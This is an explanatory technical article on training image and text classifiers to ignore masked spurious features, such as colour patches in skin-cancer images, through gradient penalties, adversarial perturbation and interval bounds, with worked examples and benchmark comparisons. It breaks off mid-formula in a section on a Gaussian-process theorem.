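# Training models to ignore irrelevant input features: gradient penalties, adversarial perturbation and interval bounds

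## What does it mean for a model to rely on an input feature it should ignore?

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a label, such as "cancerous" or "harmless". Training adjusts the classifier until its answers match the labels on a collection of examples. Ordinary training does not distinguish the parts of the input that the developers want the model to use from the parts that merely correlate with the label, and the trained model often uses both. Some remedies mark the parts of each input that the model should ignore and train the model to ignore them.

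A well-studied case is the public archive of skin-cancer images from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), where many photographs show a coloured patch beside the lesion. In *Interpretations are Useful*, Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) reported such patches in about half of the non-cancerous images and none of the cancerous ones. In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) identified the patches as colour calibration charts and counted them in 8,973 of 19,298 non-cancerous images (46%) and none of 2,506 cancerous ones. Within this archive, a patch therefore always indicates a non-cancerous lesion.

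A standard network learns this rule. Nauta and colleagues trained one on the archive, cut patches out of harmless images and pasted them into 361 test images of cancerous lesions, leaving out images where the patch covered part of the lesion. The share of cancers the network recognised fell from 88.6% to 19.1%. When they instead painted artificial skin over the patches in harmless images, the share it correctly called harmless fell from 99.9% to 78.8%. The network had therefore also learned a good deal about lesions, but a patch could override that. In a clinic, it could miss a cancer because someone photographed an undiagnosed lesion next to a colour chart.

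### The basic terms

A *feature* here is one number in the input. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three numbers per pixel, so it has 150,528 features. A *relevant feature* is one the model is meant to use, and an *irrelevant feature* is one it should not use, even if it predicts the label in the training data. A *shortcut*, such as "patch means harmless", is a rule based on irrelevant features that works on the training data and fails elsewhere.

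The training procedure uses a *mask* for each training example to identify the irrelevant features. The mask is a list of numbers as long as the input, with 1 for each irrelevant feature and 0 for each relevant one. For a skin image, the mask is 1 at the pixels of the patch and 0 elsewhere, and an image without a patch has a mask of all zeros. People can draw masks by hand, but Rieger and colleagues used a program that split each image into regions and selected those whose average colour was far from a typical light skin tone.

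Training lowers a *loss*, a number that measures how wrong the model's predictions are. The usual loss for a classifier is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 gives about 2.3. Developers can add terms to the loss to discourage other things. The most common addition is *weight decay*, the sum of the squares of all the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) multiplied by a constant. It pushes the parameters towards zero. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, describe its effect as smoothing, meaning that the model's output changes more gradually as the input changes. The smoothing applies to relevant and irrelevant features alike.

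The *input gradient* gives the rate at which the output changes when each feature alone moves slightly from its current value. For the function 3x₁ + x₂² at the point (1, 0.5), the input gradient is (3, 1). Training also uses a gradient with respect to the parameters, with the input held fixed.

A *perturbation* is a change to the input, and most methods need a limit on its size, called the *radius* and written κ. Suppose two irrelevant features both have the value 0.5 and κ is 0.1. Under the ℓ∞ (ell-infinity) rule, each feature may move by at most κ independently of the other, so the permitted points fill a square that runs from 0.4 to 0.6 in both directions. Under the ℓ₂ rule, the straight-line distance from the starting point may be at most κ, so the permitted points fill a disc. The point (0.6, 0.6) is in the square but outside the disc, since its distance from (0.5, 0.5) is about 0.14.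 The point (0.56, 0.58) satisfies both rules, with a distance of exactly 0.1. Mathematicians call both shapes *balls*. In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) use the ℓ∞ rule and multiply each perturbation by the mask, so that only the irrelevant features move.

### Two senses of "irrelevant"

Some papers call a feature irrelevant or spurious when it carries no information about the label. *CARMO* (2024), a paper on reward modelling, treats this case in an appendix. If each of several features is statistically independent of the target, any weighted sum of them has zero covariance with the target, so least-squares regression gives each feature a weight of zero and predicts the target's average. Ordinary training therefore ignores such features when data is unlimited. With limited data, a model may still fit chance patterns in them, but this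 is overfitting, and testing on fresh data of the same kind reveals it.

The patch is irrelevant in a different sense. It predicts the label very well, both in training and on new images from the same archive, but the model should not use it. Features of this kind are the main subject here.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) separates the two cases with a toy problem in which a network must tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The rule "any white pixel means star" uses an uninformative feature, because both kinds of picture contain white pixels, so it fails even on the training data. Location, however, was informative in the training pictures, where stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. A standard fully connected network learned the locations. It did well on new pictures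 with the same arrangement but dropped to random guessing when location no longer predicted the shape. Shape would have worked in both tests, but nothing in the training data favours shape over location.

*The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the field, formally defines a spurious attribute as one that is "non-predictive" of the label, and a spurious correlation as an association between that attribute and the label. These definitions are consistent only if "non-predictive" refers to the task in general and the association refers to the training set.

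Machine-learning researchers seldom decide whether a model should ignore a predictive feature by applying the criterion from statistics that the feature should be a cause of the label. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers and found only 12 that relied on a causal definition. Far more papers used other criteria, sometimes several at once: whether a correlation holds on new data (126), is relevant to the task (104), does harm (80) or would be used by a human (53). Causation would also be an awkward test, because a feature can be useful without causing the label. Bell and Wang give the example of the brightness of the night and the range of the tide, which are correlated only because both depend on the moon, yet someone could predict tides reasonably well from the brightness.

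Andrew Ross's master's thesis, *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018), describes a case from earlier work in which models trained on hospital records learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern in the records was real. Pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than other pneumonia patients because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used this pattern to decide who could go home would have endangered lives. Asthma is relevant to pneumonia, though, and a mask can mark it as a feature to ignore but cannot indicate that its learned effect has the wrong sign.

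A mask therefore records somebody's judgement about the task. That judgement is easy for the patch but may be harder for the background of a photograph. Rieger and colleagues warn that wrong or biased markings will produce a wrong or biased model, just as wrong labels would.

### Why not simply delete the irrelevant features?

If a column in a table of data should play no role, the developer can sometimes drop it before training. But other columns may still carry much of the same information. Rieger and colleagues trained networks on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, to predict who would reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the network wrongly recommended 47% of black defendants and 22% of white defendants for incarceration. With the race column hidden, the figures were 44% and 23%. The gap remained because the two groups also differ in other attributes, such as age.

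With images, there is no fixed list of features to drop, because the patch is in a different place in each photograph and pixels that show a patch in one can show the lesion in another. A developer would have to blank out the masked region image by image. That is possible in training, where the masks are available, but a new photograph from a clinic arrives without one. For something as conspicuous as a patch, the developer might run the mask-making program on new photographs too, but it would have to work every time, and Nauta and colleagues found that the masks from Rieger's program did not always cover the whole patch. Masks that depend on a person's judgement are not available for new images.

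If patches are deleted only from the training images, the model never trains on a patch and may still respond to one in a test image. Nauta and colleagues enlarged the masks slightly, painted artificial skin over every patch in the training images and retrained the network. On harmless images, removing the patch from a test image then changed the prediction in only 0.6% of cases, down from 21.1%. The retraining was much less effective on cancerous images. Pasting in a patch still changed the prediction in 33.5% of cases, and the share of cancers that the network recognised fell from 83.9% to 51.2%.

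Nauta and colleagues checked whether the pasted patches were hiding useful parts of the image by painting skin over the same areas, and found no comparable drop. They suggest that patches had become unfamiliar objects, to which the network responded unreliably. That may be right, but the response was not random, since the estimated probability of cancer fell in 93.4% of the images. Perhaps traces of the patches remained in the painted-over training images, or perhaps any strange object lowers a confident prediction; the experiment does not show which. The researchers also note that painted-over regions could themselves become a shortcut, because they too appear only in harmless images in the training set, although there was little sign of this.

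Another option is to throw away every training image that contains a patch, which removes nearly half the harmless examples. Rieger and colleagues included this as a baseline and scored it by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random cancerous image above a random harmless one. On test images without patches, the AUC was 0.88 with the reduced training set and 0.87 with the full set. On all test images, it was 0.93 with both. Neither test set contained a cancerous lesion beside a patch, so these scores could not reveal the failure that the pasted patches exposed.

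*Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) gives another reason to keep the marked features and discourage the model from using them, rather than delete them. Masks can be imprecise even when people make them, and deletion would remove any relevant material that a mask covers by mistake.

### Weight, local gradient and change in output

"The model relies on the patch" can mean at least three things, which are equivalent in a linear model. Suppose the output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₂ is irrelevant and its weight w₂ is 0.5. The gradient with respect to x₂ is then 0.5 at every input, and raising x₂ by 0.2 always raises the output by 0.1. The weight therefore determines both the gradient and the effect of any change in x₂.

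A neural network has no single weight for an input feature. The feature affects the output through many parameters, and later layers can amplify or cancel its effect in earlier layers. Reliance can instead be measured by the *local gradient*, which is the slope of the output at the feature's current value, or by the *change in output* when the feature takes a different value. These two measures can give very different results.

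Suppose that p is the strength of a patch, from 0 (none) to 1 (full colour), and that a made-up model gives the probability of "harmless" as 1/(1 + e^(−20(p − 0.5))). The probability rises from below 0.0001 with no patch to above 0.9999 with a full patch, but the slope is only about 0.0009 at both ends, so judging by the slope at either one, the patch seems to have almost no effect. A slope can also be steep where the feature has little effect. For example, the function 0.01·sin(1000p) has a slope of 10 at p = 0, but its value never varies by more than 0.02.

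The change in output is closer to what a doctor would care about, but it depends on which other values one tries, such as a slightly paler patch or no patch at all. Measuring it also requires keeping everything else in the image the same, which a comparison between groups of images does not ensure. In the experiments of Heo and colleagues, an ordinarily trained network correctly classified 96.5% of harmless images with a patch, but only 55.9% of those without one. Some of that gap is probably not due to the patch, because the images with patches may be easier to begin with, as both Heo's and Nauta's teams observe. Pasting a patch into an otherwise unchanged image avoids this problem.

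Gradient penalties add a term to the loss that grows with the local input gradient on the masked features. Perturbation methods target the change in output by training the model to predict correctly when the masked features take other values within the radius.

The gradient penalty came first. Ross and colleagues combined per-example masks with a penalty on the masked part of a neural network's input gradient. Annotators had marked relevant passages of text for older kinds of classifier a decade earlier, and a penalty on the whole input gradient goes back to 1992. Ross and colleagues treated the gradient as an explanation of the model's prediction and the mask as a correction to that explanation, which is why later papers call the field "machine learning from explanations". In 2023, Heo and colleagues recast the task as one of robustness. They reasoned that an ideal model's predictions should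 stay the same when irrelevant features change, so they could borrow training methods that other researchers had developed against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a network.

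## How is reliance on irrelevant features measured?

Researchers measure reliance on irrelevant features by testing a model on images in which those features no longer match the label, or by examining the model's input gradient. Accuracy on ordinary test images cannot reveal a shortcut, because images from the same source as the training data contain the same shortcut. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, compared 42 pretrained image classifiers and found that models with equal accuracy on ordinary images could differ greatly in accuracy once noise covered everything outside the object.

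### The benchmarks

*Decoy-MNIST* adds a *decoy* to every image in MNIST, a collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. The decoy is an area whose colour or brightness reveals the digit in training but not in testing. The two papers that compare most of the methods discussed here use different versions of the dataset.

Ghitu and colleagues use the older design, with a small grey patch in a randomly chosen corner. The patch's shade corresponds exactly to the digit in training but is unrelated to it in testing. Heo and colleagues place a coloured block beside the digit, filling half the image, and randomly swap the two sides. In their test images, the block has the colour assigned to a different digit. They wanted a harder task because all the methods had done equally well on an earlier version with far fewer irrelevant pixels.

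An *untreated* model, meaning one trained with the usual loss alone, averages 15.1% accuracy on the half-image version, where guessing would give 10%. On the corner-patch version, an untreated model averages 63.9%, so it still recognises many digits by their shape. With the same gradient penalty, accuracy is 72.5% on the half-image version and 92.2% on the corner-patch version. The two teams also used different networks. Scores from the two papers are therefore not comparable, although both tables have a column headed "Decoy-MNIST".

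Ghitu and colleagues built two more datasets in the same way. *Decoy-DERM* takes colour images of skin lesions from an existing benchmark and adds a coloured patch in one corner, which again matches the label only in training. An untreated model averages 50.3%, about as good as guessing between two labels. *Decoy-IMDB* uses 50,000 film reviews, half of them for training, which the model must classify as positive or negative. The researchers put the word "spielberg" in front of every positive training review and "jonah" in front of every negative one. Each test review gets one of the two words at random, in a random position.

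The other three benchmarks contain shortcuts that nobody planted. *ISIC* is the skin-cancer archive with the coloured patches. Heo and colleagues' copy has 2,282 images of cancerous lesions and 19,372 of harmless ones. They note that the patches are probably not the only misleading pattern in the archive, so a model could ignore them completely and still use other shortcuts.

*Plant* contains photographs of leaves, about half of which have a disease that causes black spots. Schramowski and colleagues found in 2020 that standard models used the nutrient solution behind the leaf and did badly on images from outside the laboratory. The masks mark the background.

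*Salient ImageNet* adds masks to ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 classes. It used an existing network trained to resist adversarial examples and found, for each class, the five units in the last hidden layer that best predicted the class. For each unit, five paid workers viewed images that strongly activated it and judged whether it responded to the object itself, a separate object or the background. The majority decided whether the unit's feature was relevant. The mask for an image is a map of where the unit responds in that image.

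The first version covered 232 classes and 52,521 images. Singla and colleagues extended it to all 1,000 classes and more than a million images. Workers judged 630 of the 5,000 class-unit pairs irrelevant, including all five units in 15 classes. A second group of workers checked whether each unit picked out the same thing in many images. They confirmed 96.5% of the relevant pairs but only 86.8% of the irrelevant ones, so the masks for irrelevant features are less dependable. Whether a feature is relevant can also depend on the class, as a mountain is irrelevant to "marmot" but relevant to "volcano".

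Heo and colleagues used only six of the classes, about 600 images in total, and tested on a quarter of them. Ghitu and colleagues seem to have used an even smaller test set. Every accuracy they report on this benchmark matches a whole number of correct answers out of 112 (111 correct is 99.1%, 110 is 98.2%), although a multiple of 112 would also fit. With 112 test images, a single image changes the accuracy by almost a full percentage point.

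### Worst-group accuracy

*Worst-group accuracy* is a model's lowest accuracy on any group of test examples. In ISIC, the groups are harmless examples with a patch, harmless examples without one, and cancerous examples. The groups are the ten digits in Decoy-MNIST and the two labels in Plant.

Worst-group accuracy keeps a large or easy group from hiding a failure. A model that labeled every ISIC image harmless would be right 89% of the time, but its worst-group accuracy would be zero. Both teams also report an average in which each group counts equally. The untreated ISIC model of Heo and colleagues was right on 96.5% of harmless images with a patch, 55.9% of harmless images without one, and 79.6% of cancerous images. Its worst-group accuracy is therefore 55.9%, and its average is 77.3%. The low accuracy on harmless images without a patch is consistent with a model that uses the patch as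 a sign of harmlessness and so labels too many images without one as cancerous.

The archive has no cancerous lesions beside a patch, so worst-group accuracy cannot measure how a model performs on them, although this is where the shortcut would do the most harm. Measuring that requires an artificial test, such as pasting patches into images of cancerous lesions.

Worst-group accuracy can also rise without any change in which features the model uses. Suppose a developer raises the threshold at which the untreated ISIC model classifies a lesion as cancerous. Accuracy on harmless images without a patch goes up, and accuracy on cancers goes down. If each point gained in one group meant a point lost in the other, both would reach about 68%, slightly above the best worst-group accuracy in the comparison by Heo and colleagues (67.5%). The actual trade-off may be much worse, but their comparison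 does not include an untreated model with an adjusted threshold. Their gradient penalty did produce a shift of this kind: accuracy on harmless images without a patch rose from 55.9% to 67.1%, and accuracy on cancers fell from 79.6% to 63.2%. Group accuracies alone cannot distinguish reduced reliance on the patch from a general tendency to diagnose cancer less often.

Worst-group accuracy also depends on whether the worst group is picked before or after averaging across runs. Heo and colleagues trained each model three times, took the accuracy of the worst group in each run and averaged the three results. This gave 55.2% for their model trained with random noise. The lowest average for any single group was higher, at 62.3%, because different groups were worst in different runs.

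Readers also need to know how the groups are defined to interpret worst-group accuracy. On Decoy-IMDB, the untreated model of Ghitu and colleagues has an average accuracy of 50.0% and a worst-group accuracy of 0.1%. If the groups are the four combinations of sentiment and planted word, these scores fit a model that follows the word and ignores the review, since it would be right in two groups and wrong in the other two. If the groups are positive and negative reviews, the same scores mean that the model gave nearly every review the same label.

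### Replacing the irrelevant region

A more direct test changes only the irrelevant region of the image. Heo and colleagues had no photographs of leaves from outside the laboratory, so they replaced the background of each Plant test image with a single colour, the average of all pixels in the training set. They chose the average to keep the new images as close as possible to the usual range of pixel values. They also tried filling the background with random noise at three strengths.

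The choice of filling has a large effect on the result:

| Plant background in the test images | Untreated model | Gradient penalty | Adversarial perturbation training plus gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average colour | 54.8% | 68.2% | 76.7% |
| Weak noise (1) | 43.5% | 66.1% | 67.2% |
| Medium noise (10) | 38.1% | 53.4% | 60.6% |
| Strong noise (30) | 22.0% | 34.8% | 50.8% |

The figures are worst-group accuracies from Heo and colleagues. The two treated models are practically tied under weak noise but 16 points apart under strong noise. A test with only one kind of filling could therefore support either conclusion about the value of combining the methods, depending on the filling used.

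Any filling also makes the image unfamiliar, and a model may fail for that reason alone. The pasted patches in the experiment by Nauta and colleagues had the same problem. A fall in accuracy is therefore an imperfect sign that the model relies on the removed feature, while unchanged accuracy is stronger evidence that it doesn't, at least for the filling tried. But accuracy changes only when a predicted label changes, so it stays the same if removing a patch lowers the probability of "harmless" from 0.99 to 0.55.

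Accuracy under noise and the drop in accuracy from the original images can also rank models differently. On Salient ImageNet, noise in the irrelevant regions reduced the accuracy of Heo and colleagues' untreated model from 96.4% to 87.5%, and that of the model with a gradient penalty from 88.3% to 82.2%. The penalised model had the smaller drop but was less accurate both with and without noise.

### Relative core sensitivity

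Noise damages any image to some extent, so Singla and colleagues proposed a score that compares the damage in two places. *Relative core sensitivity* (RCS) uses the accuracy with noise on the irrelevant region, here called a_irr, and the accuracy with noise on the relevant region, a_rel. If ā is the average of the two, then

RCS = 100 × (a_irr − a_rel) / (2 × min(ā, 1 − ā)).

Suppose a model scores 0.9 with noise on the irrelevant region and 0.6 with noise on the relevant one. The difference is 0.3 and the average is 0.75. The denominator is twice the smaller of 0.75 and 0.25, which is 0.5, so the RCS is 100 × 0.3 / 0.5 = 60.

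The denominator is the largest difference that two accuracies with this average could have. With an average of 0.75, the most extreme pair is 1.0 and 0.5, because an accuracy cannot exceed 1. RCS expresses the actual difference as a percentage of the largest possible difference. It is 100 at best, zero if noise reduces accuracy equally in both regions, and negative if noise on the irrelevant region reduces accuracy more.

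When the average accuracy is at least 0.5, the formula simplifies to RCS = 100 × (e_rel − e_irr) / (e_rel + e_irr), where e_rel and e_irr are the error rates under noise on the relevant and irrelevant regions. In the example, the error rates are 0.4 and 0.1, so an RCS of 60 means that noise on the relevant region causes four times as many errors as noise on the irrelevant region. On Salient ImageNet, Ghitu and colleagues report an RCS of 48.5 for an untreated model and 68.5 for one version of their method, R4, which keeps the masked gradient small in a neighbourhood of each training image. Both models have an ordinary accuracy of 99.1%. If their accuracy under noise averages at least 0.5, the ratio of e_rel to e_irr is about 2.9 for the untreated model and 5.3 for the R4 model.

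Models that respond very differently to noise can have the same RCS. Accuracies of 0.99 and 0.97 give an RCS of 50, and so do accuracies of 0.30 and 0.10, although noise hardly affects the first model and leaves the second nearly useless. A model that makes no errors with noise on the irrelevant region scores 100 even if noise on the relevant region causes only one error. RCS should therefore be reported with the two accuracies. On a small test set, a few images can also change it substantially. With 112 images, seven errors under relevant noise and one under irrelevant noise give an RCS of 75, and a second error under irrelevant noise reduces it to 56.

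The size of the regions also affects the score, because noise over most of an image destroys more than noise over a small part. The score can also penalize reasonable reliance on the surroundings. Singla and colleagues give the example of a burning match, where the flame counts as irrelevant to the class "matchstick" but can be so bright that it hides the stick. The flame is then the best evidence that a match is there, yet a model that uses it gets a worse score.

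### The size of the masked gradient

All the measures so far need altered or specially grouped test images. The input gradient needs only the model, an image and its mask. Heo and colleagues summarise it with two numbers. If g is the input gradient for one example and m is its mask, then m ⊙ g keeps the gradient on the irrelevant features and sets the rest to zero, and (1 − m) ⊙ g does the reverse. The double bars stand for length, the square root of the sum of squares:

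s₁ = median of ‖m ⊙ g‖

s₂ = median of ‖m ⊙ g‖ / ‖(1 − m) ⊙ g‖

The median is taken over all examples. Suppose an image has two irrelevant features with gradients 0.3 and 0.4 and two relevant ones with gradients 1.2 and 0.5. The masked gradient has length 0.5 and the relevant gradient has length 1.3, so this image contributes 0.5 to s₁ and about 0.38 to s₂. Both s₁ and s₂ should be near zero for a model that ignores the irrelevant features.

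Both numbers are useful because s₁ depends on the scale of the model's output. A classifier produces one score per class and chooses the class with the highest score. If a developer multiplies all the scores by 0.01, s₁ becomes a hundred times smaller, but the predicted labels and the ratio s₂ stay the same. A gradient penalty can likewise reduce s₁ by making the model less responsive to all input features. In Heo and colleagues' experiments, the gradient penalty gave the lower s₁, while training with interval bounds gave the lower s₂.

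The ratio grows with the share of the image that the mask covers, because the length of a gradient adds up contributions from every feature. If all features had the same gradient, s₂ would be 1 for a decoy that fills half the image and much lower for a corner patch, so values from different benchmarks are not comparable. The median can also hide a serious problem in a minority of examples. In ISIC, fewer than half of the images have a patch, and the mask is zero everywhere in the rest, so both medians over the full archive would be zero for almost any model, including one that depends entirely on the patch. This does not happen on Decoy-MNIST, where Heo and colleagues used these measures, because every image has a decoy.

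The result also depends on whether researchers differentiate a class score or the loss. When a model is confident, the gradient of the loss can be close to zero even if the confidence comes from the irrelevant feature. For example, suppose a two-class model has a loss of log(1 + e^(−z)) and a score z that changes by 5 per unit of patch strength. At z = 10, the model is almost certain of its answer, and the slope of the loss with respect to z is only about −0.000045. The gradient of the loss with respect to patch strength is then about −0.0002, although the gradient of the score is 5.

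### Can a gradient serve as evidence of reliance?

A gradient describes the model at one input and may be quite different at nearby inputs. *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (Wicker, Heo and colleagues, 2022) reviews several attacks that exploit this. It cites Dombrowski and colleagues (2019), among others, for the finding that imperceptible changes to an input can make explanation methods assign importance to arbitrary features. The attacker picks a target explanation and searches for a nearby input whose gradient resembles it.

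Other attacks alter the model's parameters instead of the inputs, so that the explanations become misleading for many inputs at once while the model stays accurate. Wicker and colleagues cite Anders and colleagues (2020) as an example of research on altering models to conceal discrimination. An auditor who looked only at gradients could approve such a model.

These findings show that networks with similar predictions can have very different gradients. They do not prove that the gradients reported in the experiments on masks are misleading, because nobody attacks the models in those experiments. Gradient penalties are a particular concern, however, because they change the parameters to make the masked gradient small and may do so without removing the effect of the patch. A small masked gradient on the training images therefore shows that the optimisation worked, but testing whether the model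 has stopped using the patch requires changing the patch.

### Certified gradient width

Wicker and colleagues responded to these attacks by limiting how much the gradient can vary. A feature's *gradient width* is the difference between its largest and smallest gradients across all inputs within a given radius of an image. For x² with x between 0.4 and 0.6, the gradient 2x runs from 0.8 to 1.2, so the width is 0.4. The exact extremes are hard to find in a network, so the method calculates lower and upper bounds guaranteed to enclose them. The difference between these bounds, the certified width, is never smaller than the true width but can be much larger. Ghitu and colleagues average the certified width over the masked features.

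The width shows how well a gradient measured at one point holds for the surrounding region. If the gradient is 0.01 at the image and the width is 0.02, the gradient stays between −0.01 and 0.03 throughout the region, and moving that feature alone by 0.1 changes the output by at most 0.003. A narrow width shows that a feature has little effect only if the gradient is also small. The linear function 5x, for example, has a gradient of 5 everywhere, so its width is zero, yet the output depends strongly on x. When Wicker and colleagues strengthened their constraint on a classifier for a toy dataset, the classifier became linear.

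Ghitu and colleagues also divide the width on masked features by the width on relevant ones and take a low ratio as a sign that the model favours the relevant features. (A sentence in their paper inverts this ratio, but their table reports masked divided by relevant.) Their results on ISIC illustrate how these measures can mislead. Rand-R4 and Cert-R4 are versions of R4 that examine the neighbourhood of each image, Rand-R4 by random sampling and Cert-R4 with interval bounds.

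| ISIC | Masked width | Relevant width | Ratio | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.423 | 0.45 | 0.933 | 82.0% | 51.7% |
| Gradient penalty | 0.0017 | 0.002 | 0.835 | 72.5% | 63.0% |
| Rand-R4 | 1.392 | 1.6 | 0.869 | 87.3% | 78.2% |
| Cert-R4 | 0.901 | 1.07 | 0.842 | 85.4% | 71.5% |

With the plain gradient penalty, the masked width is about 250 times smaller than in the untreated model, but the relevant width has shrunk by a similar factor and average accuracy has fallen by more than nine points. Ghitu and colleagues conclude that this model is nearly insensitive to relevant and irrelevant features alike and learns poorly from any part of the image. A steep but linear response would also give tiny widths, though the loss of accuracy makes their interpretation plausible. The problem can't be seen from the masked width alone, or from the ratio,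 which at 0.835 is the lowest of the eight methods they compare.

On ISIC, Rand-R4 has the best worst-group accuracy in the table but a masked width more than three times that of the untreated model, so a narrower width does not go with better worst-group accuracy there. The two measures agree better on the corner-patch Decoy-MNIST, where the masked width falls from 497 in the untreated model to 0.93 with Cert-R4 and the worst-group accuracy rises from 22.4% to 94.7%. However, Cert-R4 minimises a bound on the gradient's variation during training, so its narrow width partly measures how well the training met its objective.

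A large width is also hard to interpret because interval bounds become very loose in bigger networks. On Decoy-DERM, the gradient penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 48.4% to 68.3% but reduced the masked width only from 6,742 to 5,763. Either the gradient still varies enormously around each image, or the bounds are too loose to reflect the improvement seen in accuracy.

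## Why can a gradient penalty leave the reliance in place?

A gradient penalty flattens the model's output with respect to the masked features at each training example. Away from those examples, changing the masked features can still change the output by any amount unless the function as a whole is smooth. Developers usually get that smoothness from weight decay, which also weakens the model's response to relevant features.

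### The loss and its cost

For one training example, the loss that Ross and colleagues proposed is

−log p_y + λ₁ Σ_d (m_d · ∂/∂x_d Σ_k log p_k)² + λ₂ Σ_i θ_i²

Here p_k is the probability that the model gives to class k, y is the correct class, m_d is the mask value of feature d, and the θ_i are the model's parameters. The first term is the usual loss. The second adds up the logarithms of all the class probabilities, takes the gradient of that sum, keeps the masked entries and adds up their squares. The third is weight decay, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the second and third terms.

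Training could instead increase the gradient on the relevant features. Ross and colleagues decided against this because nobody knows in advance how large that gradient should be. Even a good model may have a small gradient on these features when the input is far from the decision boundary, where the predicted label changes.

They used log-probabilities because these worked best in practice, and a two-class example suggests why. Let z be the score that determines the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) of the first class. If z changes at rate z′ with the irrelevant feature, p changes at rate p(1 − p)z′, which is almost zero once the model is confident. The sum of the two log-probabilities changes at rate (1 − 2p)z′, which is then close to z′ in size. In the made-up patch model described earlier, z rises by 20 per unit of patch strength. At a full patch, the slope of the probability is only about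 0.0009, but the slope of the summed log-probabilities is about −20, so a penalty on the summed log-probabilities would be large. At p = 0.5, however, the slope of the sum is zero whatever z′ is, so this penalty is zero even if the model relies on the feature.

Later papers write the loss more simply. Ghitu and colleagues give it as

ℓ(f(x), y) + λ‖m ⊙ ∇f(x)‖² + β‖θ‖²

where ℓ is the usual loss, f(x) is the model's output, ∇f(x) is its input gradient and β is the strength of the weight decay. This form leaves open whether f is a probability, a class score or something else, although the patch example shows that the choice can decide whether the penalty has any effect.

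Tuning λ₁ on held-out data is risky because data from the same source contains the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the penalty is about as large as the usual loss. In their test, setting λ₁ off by a factor of ten made little difference, but a far stronger penalty reduced the model's accuracy to chance.

Computing the input gradient takes about as much computation as a prediction. Training with the penalty takes more, because the optimiser has to differentiate that gradient again, this time with respect to the parameters. Heo and colleagues measured 2.3 times the ordinary training time on ISIC.

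### What the 2017 experiments found

Ross and colleagues used a small network with two hidden layers of 50 and 30 units. In their first dataset, made up of 5-by-5 images, two rules both gave the correct label: the four corners had the same colour, or the three pixels in the middle of the top row all had different colours. The untreated network learned the corner rule every time. With masks on the corners, it switched to the other rule. This took about 1,000 masked examples, or only 50 if every training batch included some.

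The second dataset joined two unrelated tables. Each row had 4 measurements of a flower and 30 of a breast tumour, and either set was enough to predict the label. The network trained without the penalty was right on 92% of test rows, and on 81% without the flower measurements. A network trained with the penalty on those measurements was about equally accurate with and without them.

The third was the original Decoy-MNIST, with a 4-by-4 grey patch in one corner. The decoys reduced accuracy from 96% on ordinary MNIST to 55%, and the penalty brought it back to that ordinary level.

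These are real successes, but Decoy-MNIST was a fairly mild test. The patch had ten evenly spaced shades in training, one per digit, and the test images used the same range of shades. To satisfy the penalty and still use the patch, the network would have needed a staircase-like function, flat at each of the ten shades and steep in between. A small network probably does not learn such a function easily. In ISIC, what matters is whether an image has a patch. The mask is all zeros for images without one, so the penalty constrains the slope only at images with a full patch.

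### Zero gradient at every training point

Suppose an irrelevant feature x is +1 for every training example of one class and −1 for every example of the other. The model outputs clip(10x, −1, 1), which is −1 for x below −0.1, 1 for x above 0.1, and 10x in between. The sign of the output is the predicted label. The function is flat at both training values, so its gradient there is zero, and the penalty is zero however large its weight λ is. Yet the output depends only on x, and changing x from 1 to −1 reverses the prediction.

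A network needs only two hidden units to compute this function, since clip(10x, −1, 1) = relu(10x + 1) − relu(10x − 1) − 1, where relu(a) is a when a is positive and 0 otherwise.

The flat shortcut can also minimize the training objective. If the relevant feature gives the wrong answer for a few training examples, a model that uses it still has some loss, while the flat shortcut fits every example and incurs no penalty. Raising λ does not change which solution has the lower objective.

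Training may still fail to find the shortcut, which helps explain why the penalty often works. If we replace the 10 with an adjustable weight w and use squared error as the loss, the total for w between 0 and 1 is (1 − w)² + λw². This is lowest at w = 1/(1 + λ), rises to λ as w approaches 1, and drops to zero beyond that. With λ = 1 and small steps, training that starts at w = 0 settles at 0.5 and never crosses the barrier at w = 1. Training that starts at w = 10 stays there, because small changes in w leave the penalty at zero. The penalty may therefore do less for a model that has already learned the shortcut. In a network with many weights, training may also get around the barrier.

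Some experiments show signs of this behaviour. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* describes a simple two-dimensional problem in which a gradient penalty far outweighed the usual loss, and training tended to set the gradient to zero in certain regions, usually near the edges of the data. On the half-image Decoy-MNIST, Heo and colleagues raised λ from 20 to 1,000, and average accuracy stayed between 48% and 50%, well below the 72.5% of their best model with a gradient penalty. The gradient at the training points may already have been tiny, with the remaining reliance elsewhere, but a model that had become too insensitive to all its inputs could give the same result.

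### The Gaussian-process theorem

Heo and colleagues tried to prove that flatness at the training points is not enough to remove the reliance. Their Theorem 1 concerns a *Gaussian process*, a method that fits a function to data by assuming that similar inputs have similar outputs. Each feature i has a *length scale* θ_i, which determines how close two inputs must be in that feature to count as similar. Longer length scales give smoother functions. The correlation between the outputs at inputs x and x̃ is exp(−Σ (x_i − x̃_i)²/(2θ_i²)), so it is about 0.61 when the inputs differ in only one feature, by one length scale.

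In the theorem, x₁ is relevant and x₂ is irrelevant. Besides the labels, the Gaussian process receives a gradient of zero with respect to x₂ at every training point, as if someone had measured it. This represents a gradient penalty that training has satisfied perfectly. The length scales are uncertain, and 1/θ² has a gamma distribution with mean r (α/β in the paper). The theorem states that a shift of δ in x₂ changes the fitted function by at least

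2δr · Θ(x₁²x₂⁶ + δx₁²x₂⁵)

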